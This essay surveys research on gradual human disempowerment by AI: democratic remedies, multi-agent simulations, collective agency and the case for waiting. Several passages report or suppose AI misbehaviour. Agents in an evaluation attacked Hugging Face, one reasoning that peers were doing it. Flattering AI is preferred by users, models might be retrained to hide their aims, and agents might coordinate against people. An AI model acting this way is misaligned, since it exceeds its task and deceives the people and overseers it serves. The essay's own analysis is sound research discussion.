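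Suppose a generation grows up confiding mostly in AI companions, and 80% of them vote against restricting the companions. They may have found something better than their grandparents had, or the companions may have taught them to think so. We couldn't tell which from the vote, or from an assembly chosen by lottery from the same generation. Sahoo wants assemblies to act before a new kind of AI spreads, while people can still judge it from outside. He concedes that a community might still legitimately choose more AI, and he has no clear answer to that.

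An experiment could provide some evidence of whether AI companions influence how people vote. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks, and afterwards those users chose to use it less than a comparison group did. A government could pay 2,000 randomly chosen people to give up AI companions for three months and then compare their votes with everyone else's. A large difference would suggest that the companions were influencing the result, although three months without them wouldn't undo influence that began in childhood.

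Tom Davidson is less worried in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that AI may produce most culture but argues that people will still have most of the money, and so will decide what sells. He also expects exploitation by AI to correct itself, because the people it exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing.

Kulveit replied in the comments that this treats preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. His example was anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no economic power, that influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that make the culture, so they will still control what shapes their preferences. Another commenter thought that content favouring people could compete even with 1% of the funding, because a small budget might soon be enough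 to make content as engaging as any other.

Davidson is probably right that a paying audience would reject culture that was openly hostile to it. But advertisers pay for much of what people read and watch. He also expects a small fraction of people to own most capital, so only a few owners would be shaping everyone's preferences. And audiences don't reliably punish AI that misleads them, since Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations with the potential to disempower them. His correction might work for harms that show up within a few years, but it would be much weaker against a slow change that affected everyone, because there would be no unaffected people left to copy.

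### A norm that survived better machines

Chess has kept a cultural norm in favour of people, even though today's programs are far stronger than any person. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, but spectators still follow human players, and the international federation punishes players who use software during games. In 2019, it banned a grandmaster for six years after he was caught with a phone at a tournament.

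This norm has an enforcer, and spectators provide the players' income. It is easy to maintain because people watch chess to see what other people can do. Live music and sport may be similar. A haulage company that refused to let software plan its routes would deliver parcels late and lose customers. Norms favouring people therefore seem most likely to last where customers are paying for human involvement. They offer much less protection in lending, logistics or government administration, where people mostly care about the result.

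### The item with no known mechanism

Kulveit and colleagues also asked for institutions that stay robust when human labour is obsolete, but they didn't explain what would make them robust. The closest existing examples are institutions that serve people who don't work, such as pension systems. Drago and Laine suggest a constitutional requirement that governments meet people's basic needs, and Germany has something similar. In 2010, its constitutional court ruled that the government hadn't properly justified the level of its basic unemployment benefit, and ordered parliament to set it again. Parliament then raised the monthly payment for a single adult from €359 to €364.

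The ruling was binding, and people with no economic leverage benefited, if only by €5. But German workers paid for the benefit, and the judges relied on ministers and officials who would obey them. Pensions have similar support, since pensioners vote and workers expect to grow old. These institutions protect people who can't work, but they do so in a society that still needs most other people's labour.

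If AI collected taxes, ran ministries and did police work, a government could ignore a court without worrying that officials would resign or taxpayers would rebel. One possible safeguard is to build AI officials that refuse unlawful orders. In an exchange with Davidson, Kulveit objected that if government AI systems were loyal to the state as an institution, people might only rubber-stamp their work, and if they were loyal to a president, the country would become a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why an AI system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. It might, but whoever could retrain the system could also change its loyalty, and the people it protected would have no way to stop them.

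Drago and Laine concede that institutional solutions alone won't be stable. They rely on keeping people economically useful for as long as possible and spreading ownership of AI in the meantime. Nobody seems to have found a way to make an institution keep serving people who have nothing to withhold from it.

| Item | As written, January 2025 | December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster, more representative democratic processes | Aspiration | Partly specified | A duty to act on the result, and a routine check for steering by AI |
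| AI outputs that people can understand | Partly specified | Partly specified | A test of whether explanations are true and usable, and a duty to explain combined effects |
| Institutions robust to human obsolescence | Aspiration | Aspiration | A mechanism |
| Forecasting tools | Aspiration | Partly specified | Someone who must act on a forecast, and evidence of accuracy over decades |
| Tools for collective bargaining | Aspiration | Partly specified | Leverage that doesn't depend on labour, and a test |
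| Cultural norms that favour human agency | Aspiration | Partly specified where a body can enforce them, as in chess; aspiration elsewhere | An enforcer, and a reason for companies to comply when the norm is costly |

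## Is aligning a whole society a research programme yet?

Kulveit and colleagues' last category of remedy covers society as a whole rather than single institutions. They called this "ecosystem alignment", and admitted in January 2025 that they had no compelling picture of a society in which people keep their influence alongside highly capable AI. They suggested borrowing from systems ecology, institutional economics and complexity science, but didn't say which problem to tackle first.

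AI companies mostly work on the smaller problem of getting each AI system to do what its developer and user intend. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses social media to illustrate why that isn't enough. A user wants meaningful connection, but the platform tracks daily active users, advertisers track ad impressions, and investors track quarterly revenue. A recommendation algorithm can serve the platform perfectly and still keep the user scrolling for hours she later regrets.

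### Ten firms that each made a sensible choice

Suppose a town has ten firms, each employing 100 workers at £30,000 a year per worker. The workers spend all their wages at these firms, split equally among them. Each firm asks a loyal and accurate AI system whether to replace its staff with an AI service that costs £600,000 a year.

The firm would save £2.4 million (£3 million in wages minus £600,000). It would lose only a tenth of what its own workers used to spend, or £300,000, so it would gain £2.1 million. This holds however many other firms have already done the same, so an honest adviser would tell each firm to go ahead. Once all ten have done so, each saves £2.4 million but loses £3 million in sales, which leaves it £600,000 a year worse off, and 1,000 people have no income.

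A real town would do better than this, because some workers would find other jobs and cheaper production would lower some prices. But no AI system in the example disobeyed or made a mistake, and no firm could have avoided the result by giving its own system better instructions. The firms needed an agreement with each other, or a government that changed the incentives for all of them.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that aligned systems can form harmful groups, and that even a well-aligned group can do harm once it interacts with real institutions. It cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents got better at achieving their goals while becoming less aligned. If this is right, ecosystem alignment will never be finished, and a research programme should look for ways to notice and correct drift.

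### Four projects on Douglas's list

In May 2025, Raymond Douglas divided the subject into smaller projects in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*. Four of them concern society as a whole, and others cover indicators, historical cases and AI that complements workers. He mostly posed questions, so the finished results in this table are suggestions.

| Project | A finished result | Who could use it |
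|---|---|---|
| Positive futures | A description of a good society with powerful AI, why it would be stable, and the steps to reach it | Legislators and AI companies |
| Simulated societies | Populations of AI agents that correctly predict how a rule or idea will spread | Regulators, before they adopt a rule; AI developers |
| Agents made of agents | A mathematical account of when a group has goals of its own, and how these affect its members' goals | People who design constitutions, companies or teams of AI agents |
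| Coordination tools | Mediators that can prove they are neutral, and ways to prove a fact without revealing private data | Negotiators, courts and AI representatives |

Douglas thought a smart and motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of his projects in 10 to 20 hours. He also promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received. According to a later edit to his post, seven arrived. His estimate seems realistic for a historical case study, but not for the mathematics of agents made of agents, which he called "super hard".

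Work on positive futures has mostly taken place at workshops on society after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. David Duvenaud and colleagues held the first in July 2025. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness could compete with "locusts", beings that use every resource to copy themselves as fast as possible. Richard Ngo argued that future beings will differ greatly in power, and that we should aim for healthy unequal relationships, like those between parents and children. Unlike children, who eventually catch up with their parents, people might never catch up with AI, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

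*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* announced a second meeting in San Diego that December, and *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* a third in Berkeley in May 2026. The Berkeley programme included a talk by Paul Christiano called "A typical, reasonably-good future". The meetings have brought together economists, political scientists and AI researchers, but the participants don't seem to have agreed on what to aim for, let alone how to get there.

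### Can generosity survive competition?

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, put something close to Carlsmith's question to AI agents. The simulation has 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, all run by a language model. Each round works as follows:

1. Every farm chooses a seed to plant.
2. Each barley farm meets a hops farm. They can brew beer only if both agree to trade.
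3. Each farm decides how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion.
4. Forty farms close. Farms that invested more are more likely to win the replacements, which inherit their "constitution", a short list of written principles.
5. The model revises every farm's constitution in the light of recent results.

Humans have no power in this economy, so they receive only what the agents choose to send. Sharing also slows a farm's growth, so competition favours farms that share less.

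Chassang compared four starting constitutions. Altruists return at least half their beer to humans and trade with anyone. Enforcers share as much but refuse to trade with farms that don't commit to returning at least 40%. Norm enforcers also refuse partners that aren't selective about their own partners. Pragmatic norm enforcers share less with selfish partners, and relax their trading rules when the average share going to humans falls below 40%. The table gives averages from ten runs of 100 rounds each.

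| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Units of beer sent to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Sharing declined over time with all four constitutions, and with the first three it averaged only about 6% over the last 20 rounds. The farms' principles about humans grew weaker or gave way to notes about which seeds grew best, though the farms rarely became openly selfish. Norm enforcers refused so many trades that total production fell by about a sixth, so they sent humans hardly more beer than ordinary enforcers did.

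A simple calculation explains why strict enforcement eventually fails. Suppose sharing farms give away half their beer and trade only with each other, and let *u* be the fraction of farms that are selfish. A selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability *u* and invests all its beer. A sharing farm finds one with probability 1 − *u* and invests half. Selfish farms therefore grow faster when

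*u* > (1 − *u*) ÷ 2, or *u* > 1/3.

If chance makes a third of the farms selfish, the rest tend to follow, but sharing recovers only if two-thirds of the farms share. Chassang's formula for rare random changes implies that all the farms in a population of ten would share about 0.2% of the time, and those in a larger population even less often.

Pragmatic enforcers avoid this trap by behaving selfishly while they are outnumbered and sharing again once they have a large majority. In the mathematical model, with suitable thresholds, the whole population is pragmatic at least half the time. But humans receive nothing while selfish farms are common. Humans can do without beer, but the same interruption in food would be disastrous.

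The decline also partly reflects how Chassang set up the experiment. Each round, the model had a 25% chance of rewriting one of a farm's ten principle slots from scratch. So even without competition, a given principle had a 2.5% chance of being lost each round and only about an 8% chance of lasting 100 rounds (0.975¹⁰⁰). Chassang chose a high rate to save computing costs. The differences between constitutions are therefore more informative than the overall decline.

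The agents could also read each other's constitutions, which would be hard to arrange between real companies. Chassang concedes that agents can't discipline each other if a few large firms account for most production. Still, the experiment has a clear measure of success, the share of output that reaches people, and a developer that writes constitutions for its agents could use the method now.

### Simulating a million people

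Douglas was particularly interested in how ideas spread among AI agents. An unplanned example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Chassang quotes investigators who found that an early agent had posted a mistaken account of how the test was scored, and that later agents accepted it. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack unethical and refused.

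Researchers can now study such effects with far larger groups. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes AgentSociety, in which more than 10,000 AI agents travel, work and shop in a simulated city. Another simulation, OASIS, supports up to a million agents and has reproduced the spread of misinformation, polarisation and herd behaviour.

Cost limits what these simulations can do. Chassang's four sets of runs needed about 1.7 million calls to a language model. A million agents each making ten decisions a day for 100 days would need a billion calls. At an assumed cent per call, Chassang's runs would cost about $17,000 and the larger simulation $10 million. OASIS saves money by keeping some agents inactive and not calling a language model for every action, but this makes the agents less realistic.

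It is also hard to know whether to believe the results. Language models have read a great deal about polarisation, so they could reproduce it without being able to predict anything new. The title of *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) fairly summarises the caution needed. A better test would be to publish a forecast before a real change. If a city planned to charge drivers for entering its centre, researchers could predict the fall in traffic and the rise in bus journeys, then compare both with what happened. A regulator would have little reason to rely on a simulation that hadn't passed several tests like this.

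### When does a group have goals of its own?

People say that a company "wants" to enter a market, though no single employee may want it. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) make this precise by counting a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal predicts its behaviour. One of their examples is an AI training method with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is trained to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic is trained to predict how good those actions will be. Neither directly pursues the real reward, but the pair behaves as though it does. They also measured how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into a single agent.

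Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, asked when joining a group benefits every member. They represent each member by the probabilities it gives to possible outcomes, which also stand for its preferences. To combine two members with equal weight, they multiply their probabilities for each outcome, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

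| Outcome | First member | Second member | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | 3% | 4.6% |
| B | 3% | 7% | 4.6% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 90.8% |

In this example, both members do slightly better in the group than alone (−0.381 against −0.386 on Lee and colleagues' logarithmic scale) because the group concentrates on the outcome they agree about. Lee and colleagues proved that this is impossible with only two outcomes, since one member can then gain only at the other's expense.

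Douglas hoped for mathematics that would explain, for example, why the US constitution hasn't led to a dictatorship. Both papers are still a long way from that. Lee and colleagues applied their theory to the competing tendencies inside a language model, and Jørgensen and colleagues can detect a collective agent but don't show how to make it serve its members. But a company that runs large teams of AI agents could already use a test for whether a team has acquired a goal that nobody gave it.

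### Rules for groups of AI agents

Other researchers have concentrated on rules for how AI agents deal with each other. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence might first appear in groups of less capable agents. They propose keeping such agents in "sandbox" economies, partly or completely sealed off from the real one, with market rules, audits and reputations. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a "governance graph" that sets out constraints on the agents, and *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) offers seven design principles.

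These proposals are more specific than anything in the January 2025 paper, but most would give whoever writes the rules more control over the agents. *Institutional AI* defines system-level alignment as getting agents to follow the preferences of "the human modellers", which leaves open whether everyone else has any say. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* acknowledges that institutions that improve a group's performance don't ensure that it serves desirable purposes.

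Edelman and colleagues deal with that problem more directly, since they want to align AI systems and institutions together. They propose richer descriptions of what people value, which would distinguish, for example, a lasting commitment to friendship from an addictive habit. In their comparison of methods, they describe this approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

Some of this work may reach users through technical standards. *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that the Linux Foundation already governs two widely used protocols for connecting AI agents to tools and to each other. A standards body like this could require agents to identify whom they work for, which would help a little with coordination.

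### Who pays for the work

A few groups now support parts of this research. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute backed the first workshop, according to its *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Lewis Hammond, a co-author of the collective agency paper, works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Su Hyeong Lee was a fellow of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Google DeepMind employs Tomašev and colleagues. The Meaning Alignment Institute coordinates more than 30 researchers, according to *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*.

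Most of these are small commitments to a paper, a fellowship or a meeting. Jan Kulveit's bargaining experiments needed a lot of engineering and computing, and they nearly stopped for lack of funding. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, he asked readers for money or free computing. Theory is cheap enough to fund through fellowships, so it may advance faster than the experiments that would test it.

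### Should AI advisers do it instead?

Ryan Greenblatt gives "civilizational alignment" low priority in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*. He thinks it is relatively hard, and that AI advisers loyal to individuals could study it when needed, with many people pooling the cost. He would welcome AI tools for coordination but thinks they are tricky to advance now.

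A commenter who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse* replied that governments are more likely to adopt coordination tools that have already worked at scale, so people should start trying them out. The commenter also doubted that AI systems that improve by optimising for measurable scores would do genuine work on questions that have no score.

Douglas partly agrees with Greenblatt. His best guess is that people will have to wait for aligned AI to solve the formal theory, though he thinks "it can't hurt to try in advance." He also expects that a solution could set off a scramble for power, and would rather it happened while people still have a decent amount of influence.

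Greenblatt's plan has a problem similar to that of the ten firms. Research on aligning society would benefit everyone, whether or not they had paid for it, so an adviser loyal to one person would often be right to suggest letting others pay. The advisers could overcome this by negotiating a binding agreement to share the cost, but they would need the coordination tools that Greenblatt would leave until later.

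He is more persuasive about the mathematics, which a much more capable AI might complete in weeks. Other parts can't be hurried. Even a brilliant AI adviser couldn't give a mediator a five-year record of fair decisions in less than five years, or check a simulation against elections that haven't happened.

| Item | As written, January 2025 | December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem alignment as a field | Aspiration | Partly specified | A shared measure of success for real societies, and steady funding |
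| Research on people and the multi-agent systems they belong to | Aspiration | Partly specified | Studies of real institutions, and someone who would act on them |
| Positive futures | Aspiration | Partly specified | The steps from here, and a way to compare one proposed future with another |
| Simulated societies | Not proposed | Actionable for comparing rules for AI agents; partly specified as a guide to human society | Forecasts checked against real events |
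| A formal account of agents made of agents | Not proposed | Partly specified | A way to make a group serve its members, and a test on a real institution |
| Tools for provable neutrality and private disclosure | Not proposed | Partly specified | Trials at scale, and a body that would adopt them |

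## Is it reasonable to wait until the problem is clearer?

Ryan Greenblatt would leave the theory of aligning society to future AI advisers. Tom Davidson would postpone most work on gradual disempowerment because he doubts that it is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing scenarios reduce to one of two familiar problems, either misaligned AI or a few people ending up with most of the power. He guesses that everyone losing influence to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of these.

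Davidson argues that owners of capital would still have an income after wages disappeared, and that a few dozen people would still lead the main governments and AI companies. If AI were aligned, those leaders could ask truthful assistants where their policies were heading. He doesn't see why they would compete so fiercely, or accept such strange cultural changes, that they disempowered themselves.

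He also thinks a slow problem leaves time to respond. An AI takeover or a coup might be unstoppable by the time anyone recognised it, so work on those is urgent. But people could see gradual disempowerment happening. By then they would understand it much better than they do now, they could use powerful AI to respond, and if everyone was losing out, everyone would want to fix it.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so he thinks refusing to hand over control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Chin and colleagues' framework leaves room for this view, since it allows humanity to keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI, but it also requires that people be able to revise their goals. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their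 influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Handing over decisions would be fairly safe while people could still take them back.

Davidson's case is in tension with his own prediction. Everyone would want to fix the problem only if everyone were losing, but he thinks it more likely that a small group would come out ahead. That group would have little reason to reverse the process and the most power to block anyone who tried. If gradual disempowerment mostly leads to concentrated power, it leads to a danger he considers urgent.

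### Would self-interest be enough?

Greenblatt relies on self-interest too. He thinks that if each AI system faithfully served the person it worked for, some people would stay in charge even without any agreement among them. Directors, shareholders and officials would ask their AI advisers whether a new arrangement would take away their power, and vote against it if it would.

A critic answered him with a simple model. Two teams of people and AI compete, and whichever is more powerful at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The critic expects A to win and its people to lose control, even though both AI systems do exactly as they are told.

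Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and the answer depends on the kind of competition. If A grew by 30% a year and B, being more cautious, grew by 25%, B would be about two-thirds of A's size after ten years. If B's caution limited it to 10%, it would be less than a fifth of A's size. In a market, B could carry on as a smaller company, but in a war it might not survive. So Greenblatt's argument is stronger for companies under a working government than for rival states.

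Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several competing blocs, selling AI that doesn't seek power but spends most of the resources it manages on worthless aims. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies gradually stop selling models that give unwelcome warnings. Governments can't reach an agreement because neither side will let the other's AI inspect its training data. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought changes this large were unlikely.

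A co-author of the January 2025 paper replied that leaders might also give up power knowingly. Someone might accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Each person who took that deal would gain an advantage now and pressure others to do the same.

### The missing backlash

Davidson and Greenblatt expect leaders to prevent the worst. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives everyone else a larger role. He argues that gradual scenarios leave out negative feedback, in which harm provokes a reaction that limits it. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, the feedback loops all make matters worse and the public hardly resists.

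History gives some reason to expect more resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's displaced workers are often highly skilled, and Jedlička thinks they may be better able to organise. He also expects countries with different institutions to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes one smooth, worldwide decline unlikely. A prediction that AI will take over could even prove false because people who believed it mobilised in time to prevent it. He calls this kind of sudden social upheaval, caused by anticipating a technology, a "social singularity".

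This is a good objection to how smoothly events unfold in the original story, but it doesn't show that the resistance would win. The British government sent troops against the machine-breakers, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the machines spread anyway. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, that a failed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades, and that people could lose control permanently. Kulveit and colleagues considered revolt, but expected governments with advanced AI to predict unrest and stop it early.

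The prospect of a public backlash is also a weak reason to wait. People organise against a danger because somebody has described it to them, so if we are counting on resistance to save us, early warnings help to produce it.

### What gets harder with time

Kulveit and colleagues concluded that gradual disempowerment may undermine the usual ways societies correct their mistakes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* predicts the loss of people able to challenge AI, which would be one example. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that studies tracking the same institutions over many years might reveal such a decline before the worst effects, but researchers would have to start collecting the data early.

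The people who gain from AI will also resist change. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" that includes workers at AI companies and their suppliers, whose livelihoods depend on the industry's growth. That bloc would be larger in ten years than it is now. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that governments that can't agree to pause AI development will find it far harder to stop millions of companies and individuals from using AI.

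Late remedies may require influence that people have lost by then. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud imagined citizens whose only income came from the state and who therefore became something like full-time activists, campaigning for their group's share. They would be asking for help from a government that no longer needed their work or their taxes.

Jan Kulveit thinks people often overlook this problem by assuming that some other part of society will solve it. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, he compares this to a shell game, in which the hard part is always somewhere else. One commenter on the post likened it to the bystander effect, with each specialist trusting a system they understand less well.

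### How long is the warning, and how long is the response?

Waiting is safe only if the time between a clear signal and the point of no return is longer than the time needed to respond. People who favor waiting and people who favor acting now could both accept this, but they disagree about how long each period is and whether AI will make societies better or worse at responding.

The second disagreement matters a great deal. Suppose a reform takes five years of work at today's pace, and a country's ability to carry out reforms either falls or rises by 10% a year.

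| Years of waiting | Years to finish if capacity falls | Years to finish if capacity rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 | 4 |
| 6 | 27 | 3 |
| 7 | Never | 3 |

In the falling case, a government that waits seven years can never finish, because its remaining capacity adds up to less than five years of work at the original pace. In the rising case, waiting saves effort. Davidson expects something like the last column, and Kulveit something like the middle one.

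The EU's AI Act gives some idea of how long a response takes without an emergency.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | The European Commission publishes a white paper on regulating AI |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a political agreement |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force |
| August 2026 | Original date for the main high-risk duties |
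| December 2027 | New date for those duties |

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, will apply six years and seven months after the Commission proposed them, if lawmakers don't delay them again. The proposal was less than two years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models that the original text didn't contain.

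AI progressed much faster in 2026. The latest delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties is 16 months, about as long as it took the best AI systems to go from far behind professional forecasters on Metaculus to nearly level with them.

Governments can act quickly in a crisis. Sixteen days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March 2020, the United States enacted a relief package of about $2 trillion. But hospitals were filling up and businesses were closing, so the problem was obvious without statistics. If gradual disempowerment begins with a long period of rising incomes, there will be no such obvious crisis until late. Legislators could also send people money quickly but be slow to change who makes decisions.

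Nobody knows when the point of no return would come. Mowshowitz quotes an early-2025 estimate by the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple that an irrecoverable loss of control could be one to five years away, and human extinction 10 to 20. If a law proposed that spring moved at the AI Act's pace, it would not apply until late 2031, after the one-to-five-year range had ended. The estimate is one person's guess, and Mowshowitz thought the point might come sooner or might already have passed. But if the point were 20 years away, a government could wait for better evidence and still have time to pass such a law. The case for waiting therefore depends on a long warning, and nobody has yet found a threshold that would provide one.

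### Which work can wait?

Researchers at Forethought, the think tank where Davidson works, make a more selective case for delay in *Which questions can't we punt?*. They expect AI to multiply the world's capacity for research on AI strategy a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years (their range is 1.5 to 15), so they would leave many questions about the distant future until then and concentrate on decisions that people must make sooner. They make an exception for society's checks and balances, because somebody has to predict which of these will stop working as AI spreads and repair them in advance.

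A commenter on the essay worked out how much effort to put into questions that AI might answer later. Suppose a funder has £3 million for two equally important questions, and there is an even chance that AI will answer the second in time. If each doubling of the work on a question adds the same value, the funder should spend £2 million on the first and £1 million on the second. If the chance is 90%, the second should still get about £270,000. The commenter thought it was hard to be more than 90% sure, because AI might improve at engineering well before it improves at judgement, or its help might come too late to persuade anyone.

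Mowshowitz would also accept asking AI for a solution, but only as a fallback. He worries that people will first take irreversible steps, such as making extremely capable AI available to everyone.

Research into the mathematics of how groups form goals can probably wait, because the answer will be just as useful if AI finds it in 2030. Public bodies have less room to delay protecting their staff's ability to work without AI, since experienced staff retire or leave. One commenter pointed out that building a political coalition also takes time, no matter how good the advice is.

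### Remedies that help under more than one diagnosis

Greenblatt thinks most of the January 2025 proposals would do little about power-seeking AI or people who use AI to seize power. He is right about several, but some would help with either danger, and others could make one of the dangers worse.

| Remedy | If the real danger is misaligned AI | If the real danger is concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
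| Planted-error tests and reversal drills | Helps, because staff can notice and undo harmful decisions | Helps somewhat, because more people know how the institution works |
| Human police officers, soldiers and judges | Helps, because AI can't use force alone | Helps, because people can refuse orders |
| AI outputs that people can understand | Helps | Helps if courts and the public see them |
| Bars on AI owning assets | Helps | Little effect, since the current owners keep what they have |
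| AI taxes and a one-time endowment | Little effect | Helps if ownership spreads, but could make it worse if people come to depend on the state |
| Faster legislatures and binding citizens' assemblies | Little effect, unless AI steers them | Helps |
| AI representatives | Could make it worse, because millions of people might rely on the same flawed model | Helps if they are equally strong, but could make it worse if the rich have better ones |
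| Mandatory interoperability | Could make it worse, because more firms could retrain powerful models | Helps |
| Tools that let AI agents make binding agreements | Could make it worse, because agents could use them to work together against people | Depends on who has them |
| State control of AI-made culture | Little effect | Could make it worse |

The first three rows are the safest choices because they help no matter which diagnosis is right. They also keep people necessary, which limits the damage from misaligned AI. A commenter on Davidson's post said that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if the economy still needed people.

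Davidson would support some of the other remedies despite his doubts. He suggested the endowment, and he wants people to be the ultimate owners of any AI-run company unless there is strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned. He objects to keeping AI out of people's jobs once such evidence exists. A rule could meet that objection by specifying in advance what evidence would be enough to relax the restriction.

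Interoperability is harder to judge because it may reduce one danger and worsen the other. Greenblatt's plan for shared safety filters and outside inspectors would reduce the risk, but the inspectors would have to detect when a firm had retrained a model to hide its aims, and nobody can yet do that reliably.

Exemptions can also make a helpful limit harmful. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a government required human decisions in banks and hospitals but automated its army, people would be protected from some bad decisions but would lose the soldiers who might refuse to fire on them.
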